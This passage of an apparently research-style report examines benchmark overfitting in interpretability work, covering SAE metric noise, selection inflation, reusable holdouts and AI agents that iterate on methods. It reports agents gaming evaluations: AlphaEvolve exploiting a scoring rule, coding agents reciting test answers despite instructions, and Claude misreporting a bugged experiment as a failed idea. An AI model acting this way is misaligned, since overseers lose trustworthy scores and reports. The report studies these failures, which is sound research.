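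The nine metrics on which a different variant won with each seed are a clear illustration but weak evidence. With four variants and three seeds, random scores would produce three different winners 38% of the time, or on about 13 of 34 metrics. Chanin therefore relies on the variance shares.

Two metrics can pass the test and still rank different variants first. On every seed, reconstruction error was better for the variant with one sampled size, while sae-probes results at k = 5 were better for the variant with two. More runs won't resolve this conflict, so the developer has to decide which property matters.

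### Why 113 datasets beat five

The datasets in sae-probes come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which used them to test whether SAEs help train better classifiers and found that, on average, they did not. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets and the names of basketball players.

Averaging over more tasks reduces noise because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If the errors are independent, noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Sparse probing's five datasets supply 35 tasks, so moving to 113 would then reduce noise by a factor of √(113/35), or about 1.8. At k = 5, the standard deviation fell from 0.003 to 0.002, which is close to the predicted reduction. At k = 1, it fell from 0.009 to 0.001, which is much more than predicted.

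Two other differences may explain the rest. Many of the 35 tasks draw on the same source, such as one collection of biographies for several professions, so their errors probably cancel out less. sae-probes also uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalise large weights in each classifier, which makes the result less dependent on one training recipe. Chanin credits both the datasets and the cross-validation but did not test them separately. Using many datasets does not guarantee low noise. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier probing metric that used 61 datasets and that its own developers called quite noisy.

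Using varied datasets also helps prevent overfitting to the quirks of any one source. An SAE design that happens to suit biographies can noticeably raise a five-dataset average, but a single source has much less effect on an average over 113 datasets.

### Scoring explanations without reading them

Repeatable scores can also come from a shortcut in the test data. In fuzzing, one version of automated interpretability, a language model reads an explanation of a feature and a text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 such runs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. The runs covered 500 random features from GPT-2 small.

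The software had cropped the texts that activated a feature around the token with the strongest activation, so that token was at the centre of 91.3% of them. Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, without using the explanation or the words. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating texts, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

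Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks in non-activating texts were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880 and no longer be clearly ahead. But a second rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

These rules don't work on SAEBench, which shows its texts without marks. The language models also showed little sign of using the shortcut. They rarely followed the centre rule in the 16 cases per model where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also didn't find that the cropping changed which features ranked highest.

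The danger is greater for anyone who trains or tunes a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model on the cropped texts to predict where a feature fires, and its predictions correlated at 0.526 with the true activations of new features. The same model trained without explanations still reached 0.438. The full model fell to 0.193 on texts cut at random positions, which suggests it had learned a good deal about how the software crops text, although those texts also differed in length and composition.

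A developer can look for such shortcuts by shuffling the explanations between features, and by reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores explanations. On the randomly cut texts, a commercial scorer reached 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it clearly used the explanations.

### When one benchmark validates another

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, wanted an interpretability score that needs no language model as a judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, such as one about an extremely powerful computer and one about a useless machine. For each pair, CE-Bench finds the latent whose average activation differs most between the two stories (C), and the latent that deviates most from its usual level across all stories (I). The final score also includes a penalty for the SAE's number of active latents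 (S):

score = C + I − 0.25 S

CE-Bench gives the same result on every run only because it always uses the same stories. The SAEs might rank differently on another set of stories, and rerunning the benchmark would not reveal this.

Gulko and colleagues validated the score by its rank correlation with SAEBench's interpretability scores, which they call ground truth. The correlation was 0.71 across 48 SAEs. They had chosen the penalty weight of 0.25 by comparing several values on these same SAEs, and using no penalty gave a correlation of 0.55. They also compared ways of combining the latents on these SAEs, and the alternatives gave 0.58 and 0.19. Their other 45 SAEs have no SAEBench scores, so nobody has checked the tuned formula on SAEs that weren't used to tune it.

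Independent noise in either benchmark lowers the correlation between them, so even if SAEBench is unreliable, a value of 0.71 suggests that both scores reflect something real, though not necessarily the quality of the SAE. Adding the penalty raised the agreement considerably, so part of what the two share is a preference for SAEs with few active latents. The missing comparison is how well the number of active latents alone would predict SAEBench's scores. The benchmarks also share a limitation, since CE-Bench uses only the latents' activations and shuffling the decoder would therefore leave its score unchanged, as it does for automated interpretability.

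Agreement between metrics across very different SAEs is also weak evidence that they will agree on close variants. In the audit, the average rank correlation between SAEBench's own informative metrics was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but only 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. Gulko and colleagues tested SAEs that varied in design, width and sparsity, which makes agreement easier to get.

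Disagreement between metrics can be just as misleading as agreement. On the synthetic data, MCC, which measures the true features directly, had a correlation of −0.64 with SCR top-500. A team that used SCR top-500 as its reference would therefore have rejected MCC.

A more informative check compares a score with how well SAEs do something people want them for. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and compared SAEBench's automated interpretability score with how well each SAE could steer a model's output towards a chosen concept. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.298, which means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For comparison, CE-Bench and SAEBench agree on 77% of pairs. A developer who wants SAEs for steering should therefore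 test them on steering. The weak correlation doesn't make the interpretability score wrong, because steering is only one use and a language model judged the steering too.

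## Estimating how much repeated selection inflates a score

Chanin's smallest reliable difference applies only to one planned comparison, but developers often try dozens of settings and report the best score. Even if all the settings are equally good, that score will probably be too high, by an amount that depends on how many settings they tried and how much the scores vary.

### Three parts of a score

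The score of variant v on testbed t can be written as

S(v, t) = q(v) + u(v, t) + e

Here q is the variant's general quality, its average score over all the testbeds a developer cares about. The testbed-specific effect u is how much better or worse than q the variant scores on this testbed, consistently across reruns. The noise e changes with the sampled prompts and the random seed. Selection on noise favours variants with a high e, and fitting to testbed quirks favours variants with a high u.

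If a benchmark fixes its prompts and seeds, e looks like part of u, but it is still noise.

### The best of n equally good variants

Suppose a developer tries n variants with the same q, and that u and e are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_u and σ_e. The scores then have standard deviation s = √(σ_u² + σ_e²). The chance that all n scores lie less than z standard deviations above the mean is Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the best score, and its average is

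c(n) = ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the normal density. The expected inflation is c(n) × s. If the developer selects on the average of T testbeds, each with its own effects and noise, it is c(n) × s / √T.

The table applies this to two cases. In the first, the variants differ only through noise of 0.021, the value Chanin measured for TPP top-50 on one SAE. The second is a made-up example with a testbed effect of 0.05 and noise of 0.01, which give s = 0.051.

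| Variants tried | c(n) | Noise of 0.021 only | Testbed effect, one testbed | Testbed effect, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.039 | 0.095 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.047 | 0.115 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.053 | 0.128 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.068 | 0.165 | 0.052 |

The first few dozen attempts do most of the damage. Going from 50 variants to 1,000 raises the inflation by less than half.

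In the noise-only case, the best of 50 variants gains 0.047 from luck, half of the 0.094 that Chanin's SAE scored. If the noise is known exactly, a new SAE has to beat a baseline by 1.96 × √2 × 0.021 = 0.058 to be significantly better. An SAE that is only as good as the baseline would reach that lead by luck 2.5% of the time in a single planned comparison, but the best of 50 such SAEs would reach it about 31% of the time. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of variants, raises the required lead to 0.098. A simpler remedy is to rerun the winner with fresh seeds and report only the new score, which removes all of the inflation in the noise-only case.

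Rerunning removes little of the inflation in the second case. With fresh prompts and seeds on the same testbed, the winner would keep an average of 0.110 of its 0.115 advantage, because nearly all of that advantage comes from u. On a new testbed, it would keep none on average. Using 100 times as many prompts would cut the noise from 0.01 to 0.001 but reduce the inflation only to 0.112. Selecting on the average of ten testbeds would reduce the inflation to 0.036.

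Selecting on more testbeds also finds better methods. Suppose the 50 variants in the second case also differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.02 (another invented number). If we selected on one testbed, the winner would beat the average variant by 0.123, but only 0.016 of that lead would come from higher quality. If we selected on the average score across ten testbeds, the lead would be 0.058, and 0.035 of it would come from higher quality.

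### Variants that resemble each other

The calculation assumes independent variants, but versions of one method usually share most of their code and do well or badly on the same prompts. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the inflation is only √(1 − ρ) times as large. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that 27 correlated variants require the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation.

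The correlation has to be measured on the same score that is used for selection. In one family of fine-tuned language models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all test questions, but 0.46 for the average of two benchmarks, which is the kind of score the leaderboard ranks by. The smaller benchmark had few questions, so it contributed most of the noise in the average. For the best of 50, a correlation of 0.90 implies an inflation of 0.71 standard deviations, and 0.46 implies 1.65. The estimate also depends on the unit resampled, and the correlation rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions.

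### Why adapting to scores is worse than choosing from a list

Picking the best method from a fixed list uses the scores only once. A developer who looks at each score before deciding what to try next can end up with a method that combines many changes that scored well by chance.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer tries 20 changes to a method, none of which improves it in general. Each raises or lowers the score on one testbed by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the effects add up. Adopting only the best change inflates the score by 1.87 × 0.01 = 0.019 on average. Keeping every change that raised the score inflates it by about 0.080, because each of the 20 changes adds 0.004 on average, counting the dropped ones as zero. This is equivalent to picking the best of 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, using only 20 tests.

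The theory of test-set reuse describes the same difference. As Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, the largest error in the scores of n classifiers chosen in advance is on the order of √(log n / N), where N is the number of test examples. With adaptive choices, it can reach √(n / N). A simple attack can produce this larger error when there are two possible answers. The attacker submits random sets of guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on every test example. Each set kept matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

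A simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that an ordinary-looking analysis can have the same effect. The simulation used 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label passed a threshold and had the same sign in both the training data and a separate holdout set of 10,000 examples. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout set. The best single attribute would be expected to score only about 52%.

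### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that allows people to consult the same hidden data many times. It needs a training set that the developer can see, a hidden holdout set, a threshold such as 0.04, and a budget B. For each variant that the developer submits, it does the following:

1. Compute the variant's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
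2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, plus some random noise, return the training score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout score with random noise added, and reduce B by one.
4. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that reveal little about any single data point. Here it keeps the answers from revealing which examples are in the holdout set.

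With high probability, every answer is within a chosen error τ of the true average, as long as the holdout set is large enough and the developer has not used up the budget B. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, the holdout set needs √B × log n / τ² examples, compared with log n / τ² for n variants chosen in advance. A developer can therefore test very many variants if few of them overfit the training set. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although its reported accuracy could be off by up to the threshold of 0.04. The simulation used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires.

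### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler algorithm for competitions, where only the best score so far matters. It keeps the test answers hidden and works like this:

1. Compute the new submission's score on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

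A submission that improves the score by less than the step therefore reveals almost nothing, and the developer can't collect small lucky gains. In a version with no step to choose, a submission has to beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between their scores.

With the Ladder, the published best score stays within roughly (log(nN) / N)^(1/3) of the true best after n submissions scored on N hidden labels, however a developer adapts. This requires a well-chosen step, the minimum improvement needed to change the published score. If every score is published in full, the error can grow as √(n / N). Blum and Hardt ran the voting attack against 4,000 hidden labels. The attack strongly biased the nearly exact scores published by Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, while the Ladder's error stayed within what random guesses would produce by chance. On 1,785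 real submissions, the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a descendant of this approach, REUSE, for AI agents that improve themselves using a fixed benchmark. REUSE tells the agent only whether a change was accepted, and divides the permitted error rate among all possible sequences of decisions.

All these guarantees apply only to new examples from the same source. If the hidden prompts are all IOI sentences for GPT-2 small, the Ladder can keep a method's score on that testbed accurate, but the score still includes u. To protect against testbed effects, N would have to be the number of testbeds instead of the number of prompts.

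### Little overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle

There is good evidence that test-set reuse does much less harm in practice than this theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-classification benchmarks that researchers had tuned on for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set, which looks like severe overfitting.

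But the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best model on the original ImageNet test set scored 82.9% there and 72.2% on the new one, where it ranked third. Each extra point on the old test sets corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on the new ImageNet. Overfitting should have made these gains smaller than one point, because researchers had had more time to tune later models to the old test sets. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they used only the images that human annotators had selected most often, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet. Their results don't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by the same amount.

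Kaggle provides a cleaner test because it usually splits its test data at random. Entrants see their scores on one part during the competition, and the other part decides the final ranking. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions. They looked most closely at the 34 that scored entries by accuracy, each with between 1,000 and about 35,000 submissions. In most of these, the average gap was within 2 percentage points and as likely to be negative as positive. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest, the gap was at most about 1 percentage point.

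Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- Blum and Hardt suggest that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder.
- Competing models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors were independent.
- Having many possible labels also makes overfitting harder, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019).
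- Successful designs may be simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details of the test set.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the last explanation on eight datasets. An AI agent searched for good models using validation scores, and a fresh agent without those scores then largely reproduced the result from a description of at most 32 tokens. Agents told only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. When the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, many overfitted, and the gains from overfitting disappeared when another agent worked from the short description.

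### Language-model leaderboards

Recent work on language models is less reassuring, mainly because the tests are smaller and the leading models score closer together. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that luck accounted for 0.9 points of the leading score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-engineering tasks. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. This inflation comes from the limited number of tasks, so keeping the tasks private would not remove it.

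Their method could also help someone who has per-task scores for every variant. They draw many smaller random samples of the tasks, find the winner on each sample, and measure how far its score there exceeds its score on all the tasks. They average this excess over the samples, rescale it to the full number of tasks, and subtract it from the leader's score. To test this correction, they chose winners on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

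Even without selection, many rankings are uncertain. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that in 391 of them the higher-ranked model was not significantly better. Developers can also test many versions privately and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows that this inflates ratings on Chatbot Arena. Yang and Chen note that Meta tested 27 versions before one Llama 4 release.

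Publishing several scores per model weakens the Ladder's protection. The Ladder relies on only new records revealing much, and with several scores, far more submissions are the best at something. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that in the worst case the necessary test set grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks that combine five to ten tasks. When the attacker saw the task scores of all submissions that no earlier one had beaten on every task, it led on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when it saw only new records in the overall score. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

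### How far the reassurance carries over to interpretability

For prompts, it carries over well. If developers fix a list of versions in advance, such as the 243 combinations of IOI settings, the bound that Bertran and colleagues use applies even when they explore the list adaptively. With probability 1 − δ, every version's score is within

√( ln(2M / δ) / (2N) )

of its true value on that testbed, where M is the number of versions and each prompt's score lies between 0 and 1. With 243 versions, 5,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, this is 0.03. Many interpretability testbeds generate their prompts from templates, so a developer can easily produce 5,000 and draw new ones for the final test.

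The bound is too loose to be useful for testbeds because there are so few of them, even in a broad benchmark such as MIB. With N = 10 testbeds instead of 5,000 prompts, it is 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Typical inflation would be much lower than this worst case, as in the illustrative example. The bound also assumes that the testbeds are a random sample, but researchers choose them partly for convenience.

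In a similar case from the Kaggle study, one outlier's roughly 4,000 test examples were brain recordings from only seven people. Most of the other outliers had small test sets, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. They don't count these cases as overfitting from reuse, since small samples also make scores noisier. Still, their reassuring result comes from competitions with many independent examples, while interpretability benchmarks have few independent tasks and models.

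The proposed explanations also apply only in part. Variants of one interpretability method probably resemble each other, which limits the inflation from choosing among them. But developers usually see full scores on several metrics, and for IOI they can read the answer key, so they get much more information than the Ladder would give. Short descriptions protect against memorising individual prompts, but a choice that exploits a testbed quirk can also have a very short description. For example, "use zero ablation" helped ACDC on Tracr and hurt it on IOI.

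The rankings on ImageNet also stayed stable because the new images were harder for all models by similar amounts, which may not be true of new testbeds for interpretability methods. A testbed effect matters for comparing methods only if it differs between them.

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC scores allow a rough estimate of these effects. Replacing activations with corrupted ones instead of zeros raised the score by 0.330 on IOI, 0.152 on Greater-Than and 0.076 on Docstring. Without testbed effects, the three gains would be equal apart from noise. Their standard deviation is 0.13, and dividing by √2, because each gain involves two settings, gives a σ_u of about 0.09. Including the two Tracr models raises the estimate to 0.32, although part of that comes from Tracr's answer key. Three tasks are far too few for a precise figure, and most settings matter less than the replacement value. But if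 0.09 were typical, the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 0.20 on a single testbed, however many prompts it had. Developers applying this calculation to their own work also need to know n, which is easiest with a complete log of attempts. They can have such a log when an AI agent runs the search.

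## Letting AI agents do the iterating

Developers can now have an AI agent repeatedly change a method, run the benchmark and keep what scores well. This makes overfitting easier to study, because an agent can try thousands of variants where a person might try dozens, and it can save the code and score of every attempt. Researchers can later run both the accepted and the rejected variants on other testbeds. But agents usually build each version on the last, which can inflate the winning score much faster than picking from a fixed list of variants.

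### An SAE that improved overnight

The March 2026 post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* describes an attempt to improve sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial activations come from known features. The developer gave Claude Opus 4.6 a file of instructions and ran it in a loop. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and wrote a report. The developer occasionally edited the list of ideas to try.

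F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 by the next morning and reached 0.97 within another day. The similarity between learned and true feature directions (MCC) rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The developer trained a decoder on the true feature activations and estimated from it that an SAE of this width could reach an MCC of about 0.87.

The final design combined five changes. Two were already options in the developer's code: starting with many active latents and gradually reducing their number, and blocking part of the training signal between the nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE. A third sorts latents by how often they fire, so that the most frequent ones always belong to the smallest group. Claude took the other two from papers it found online. One gives slightly more weight to samples that the SAE reconstructs badly, and the other is LISTA, from a 2010 paper the developer had never heard of.

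In an ordinary SAE, a feature that is present also raises the latents of features whose directions overlap with its own. A classical algorithm called ISTA corrects such errors over many rounds, and LISTA trains a network to approximate the result in a few. Claude's version works roughly like this:

1. Encode the activation x as usual and keep the strongest latents, z.
2. Reconstruct x from z and compute the remainder, r = x − x̂.
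3. Pass r through the same encoder weights without the bias, multiply the result by a step size η, and add it to z.
4. Keep the strongest latents again.

In symbols, z_new = σ(z + η W_enc r), where σ keeps only the strongest entries.

In an invented example, two feature directions of length 1 overlap by 0.6, and the encoder uses these same directions. Only the first feature is present, at strength 1. The first guess is (1, 0.6), which overshoots, so r is −0.6 times the second direction. Encoding r gives (−0.36, −0.6), and a step size of 0.3 changes the latents to (0.89, 0.42). With a cut-off of 0.5, the first guess includes both features, but the corrected one includes only the one that is present.

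Claude got the best scores with a single correction and η = 0.3. Using more than three corrections, learning η, or learning separate encoder weights for each round seemed to improve reconstruction but made the latents match the true features less well. Matching Pursuit SAEs fail in the same way.

### Did the changes work on language models?

The LISTA encoder seemed to break on language models at its tuned setting (η = 0.3) and had no clear effect at lower settings. SAEBench's scores often conflicted, with TPP rising while SCR fell, and the developer estimated that evaluating a single change properly could easily cost over $1,000. The developer thought sorting latents by frequency was almost certainly an improvement, but had not shown this on language models either.

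Two months later, Chanin concluded that nobody should use TPP or SCR to evaluate SAEs. The disagreement between those two scores is therefore not evidence for or against the new design, and the trials did not show whether the design transfers.

To check for hill-climbing on the one synthetic model, the developer planned to build a set of models with different properties. The LISTA step is a concern because it corrects for overlap between features, which is probably greater in the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso than in a large language model. That difference could explain why the step would help less on language models, but not why the encoder would break.

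In the comments, another researcher reported that a group of Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same task with a different correction. For each active latent, their procedure computes r · d + z, where d is the latent's decoder direction (of length 1) and z its strength, and drops the latent if the result is below a threshold. In the example above, the real feature gets 0.64 and the false one gets 0. Because both searches found a way to correct for overlapping features, luck is a less likely explanation for the gain, and such corrections probably do help on SynthSAEBench. The main remaining concern is that the methods may be fitted to the benchmark's quirks, and the second researcher had not tried theirs on SAEBench either.

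Logs of such searches also need checking. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. Claude also tended to build on its first successes instead of trying very different approaches, so it explored fewer independent ideas than the number of attempts suggests.

### A search through 2,500 probes

Kramár and colleagues ran a larger search to design their classifiers of Gemini's activations, and kept separate test data. They used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. It started from a simple attention-based classifier and tried about 2,500 designs.

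Validation error fell sharply early in the run, which the researchers attribute to "climbing randomness", because some seeds happened to suit their weighted error score. They reduced the problem by training each design with several seeds. To decide whether to use more computing power to reduce noise, they also tried simulating a simplified search in which every new program had a random true improvement and a random measurement error.

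The final design still beat the starting one on the test data, with a weighted error of 2.53% compared with 3.53%, but the gain was smaller than on the validation curve. There were 100 seeds to choose from for each design, and the final design won in more than 96% of resampled comparisons. The researchers' own best design was statistically tied with the one from the search.

The search did not use jailbreaks (prompts rewritten to get past a model's safeguards) or very long harmless requests. Results on these were mixed.

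| Test data | Starting design | Early design from the search | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing jailbreaks, missed | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| Newly written jailbreaks, missed | 43.4% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| Long harmless requests, false alarms | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Long attack prompts, missed | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |

The largest improvement was on long attack prompts, most of which the starting design missed. On existing jailbreaks, both designs from the search did worse than the starting design, which the average alone would not have shown. This doesn't prove overfitting, because each result depends partly on where a design sets its threshold for raising an alarm.

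In early runs of a related search for jailbreak prompts, AlphaEvolve also exploited a scoring rule that counted a missing reply as a success, sometimes producing prompts so long that they crashed the server. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a small run, comparing the optimised score with held-out scores, and fixing whatever made them diverge before running a larger search. This is sensible, but the final comparison needs new held-out data, because the debugging has already used the original held-out scores.

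### Reciting the development tests

An agent that can read the tests may be able to raise its score without improving the method. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to invent regression models, which predict a number in one column of a table from the other columns. The models had to be accurate on 65 datasets, and their printed descriptions had to be easy for a language model to use.

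A typical test of the second goal generates data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and fits the regression model to it. GPT-4o is then given only the printed description and must answer a question such as what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and x₁ is 0. The researchers wrote 200 tests and split them at random, giving the agents 43 for development and holding out 157.

The agents had instructions not to write the answers into the descriptions, but some of the resulting models contained them anyway. Some models, most prominently those from Codex at its highest reasoning setting, scored well on the development tests and much worse on the held-out ones. The researchers often found recited answers in these models' descriptions. Among the remaining 228 models from the four runs they compared, development and held-out scores had a correlation of 0.65. That figure excludes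 the models with the largest drops, so it overstates how well the first score predicted the second in the search as a whole.

A lower held-out score isn't proof of recitation, because the tests also differed in difficulty. Across all models, the pass rate fell from 63% to 22% on questions about one standard non-linear function, but rose from 46% to 89% on questions about sine waves. The models suspected of recitation stood out because their scores fell much further than those of other models on the same tests.

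The held-out tests also used the same six kinds of question and the same judge, GPT-4o, so they couldn't show whether the designs suited that judge in particular. Singh and colleagues checked this by rescoring 41 models with GPT-5.4. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.83, and the new designs kept their advantage over standard ones. But when GPT-5.4 was the judge during a search, the agent arrived at different designs, mainly simple linear models and compact trees. The judge may have shaped the designs, although searches with the same judge also varied a lot.

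These models are not neural networks, and the tests don't involve circuits or SAE features, so we can't infer from the results how often an agent would overfit the interpretability methods this report covers. But agents could cheat in the same way when developing those methods. An agent that can open an answer key could build parts of it into a circuit-finding method, for example by giving extra weight to the layers where the IOI heads are. Singh and colleagues suggest putting the tests behind an API, so that the agent receives scores but never sees the questions or answers.

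They also gave ten of the best models from their search to data-analysis agents, whose scores on a separate benchmark rose by 8% to 73%. When the prompts promoted two existing software packages instead, they had little effect.

### Small gains that transferred

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) ran a search on neural networks and held out whole scenarios. Its benchmark consists of language models fine-tuned to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car based on its price and mileage. An interpretability agent sees ten of a model's decisions and the output of interpretability tools, and has to predict other decisions by the same model. Claude Code spent about 25.5 hours improving this agent, trying 78 variants at a cost of about $600.

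Claude worked only on car-purchase models that had not learned to explain their decisions. At first it compared variants on four models, which took about four minutes. Then it noticed that the same code could score 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in the next, because the language models that interpret the tool outputs don't always give the same answers. This 6.2-point difference is larger than the improvement during the search, from 78.0% to 83.4% on a set of 40 models. Claude switched to the larger set and later averaged several runs per variant. It used another 66 unseen models only twice, near the middle of the search and at the end.

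The table compares the final version with two gradient-based methods. Basic gradients measure how sensitive the decision is to each input field, and relevance patching (RelP) refines this approach.

| Models tested | Basic gradients | RelP | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car purchases (used in development) | 76.8% | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| Other scenarios | 78.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Models trained to give misleading explanations | 77.6% | 78.7% | 79.5% |

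The final version's lead over RelP shrank from 2.0 points in the development setting to 1.4 and 0.8 elsewhere. The two methods' confidence intervals overlap in all three settings. The final version was also better at identifying which fields a rule uses, by about 5 points on car purchases and 2 to 3 points elsewhere.

The lead over basic gradients shrank much more, from 5.9 points to about 2. But RelP's lead over basic gradients also fell, from 3.9 points to about 1, and RelP existed before this search. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from differences between the scenarios rather than from overfitting by Claude.

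Testing on held-back scenarios can't detect overfitting to a quirk that all the scenarios share. Every hidden rule in Pando is a decision tree with at most four fields. One of Claude's most successful additions constructs simple threshold rules, such as "mpg is at most 32", and another tells the language model to start with one or two fields. Both suit small decision trees and might be useless on a model that decides in another way. A fairer test would use models with hidden rules of a different form.

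Zhong and colleagues also recorded all 22 human inputs. Most were about setup or restarting the loop, but after 21 small changes had produced little progress, a human told Claude to "try more radical approaches". Claude then came up with the threshold rules. Without this record, readers might have thought the agent searched more independently than it did.

### Agents that may already know the circuit

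Holding back test files doesn't help if the agent learned the answers during training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined this risk with six published circuit analyses. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of each circuit and asked it to work out their roles by experiment. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones.

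The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one step. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it named all three name-mover heads and all four S-inhibition heads by layer and number, though it made a few mistakes elsewhere in the list. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

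This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and didn't reproduce the published findings perfectly. On another task, tracking objects in boxes, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit but often guessed a similar general mechanism.

To find out whether Claude relied on its memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real IOI results with shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. Claude therefore can't have relied on memory alone, or its accuracy would have stayed the same even with useless evidence. Accuracy may have held at lower noise levels because Claude filled the gaps from memory, or because the real pattern was still visible.

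Another control would be to shuffle the attention heads within each layer. Moving all of a head's weights together changes its number without changing what the model computes. An agent that relied on remembered head numbers would make mistakes on the shuffled model, while one that relied on experiments should do as well as before. The same control would work for an agent that develops a circuit-finding method.

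Agreement with a published analysis is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent could therefore lose points for describing the head more accurately than the published analysis did.

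Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published explanation. It measures how much the model's output changes when parts of two heads' weights are swapped. If the agent has grouped heads by their real function, swaps within a group should change the output less than swaps between groups. On IOI, the score agreed well with the published grouping in GPT-2 small (a rank correlation of 0.74) but not in Pythia-160M (0.03). The score doesn't test whether the agent's description of a group is right, and they call it a proof of concept.

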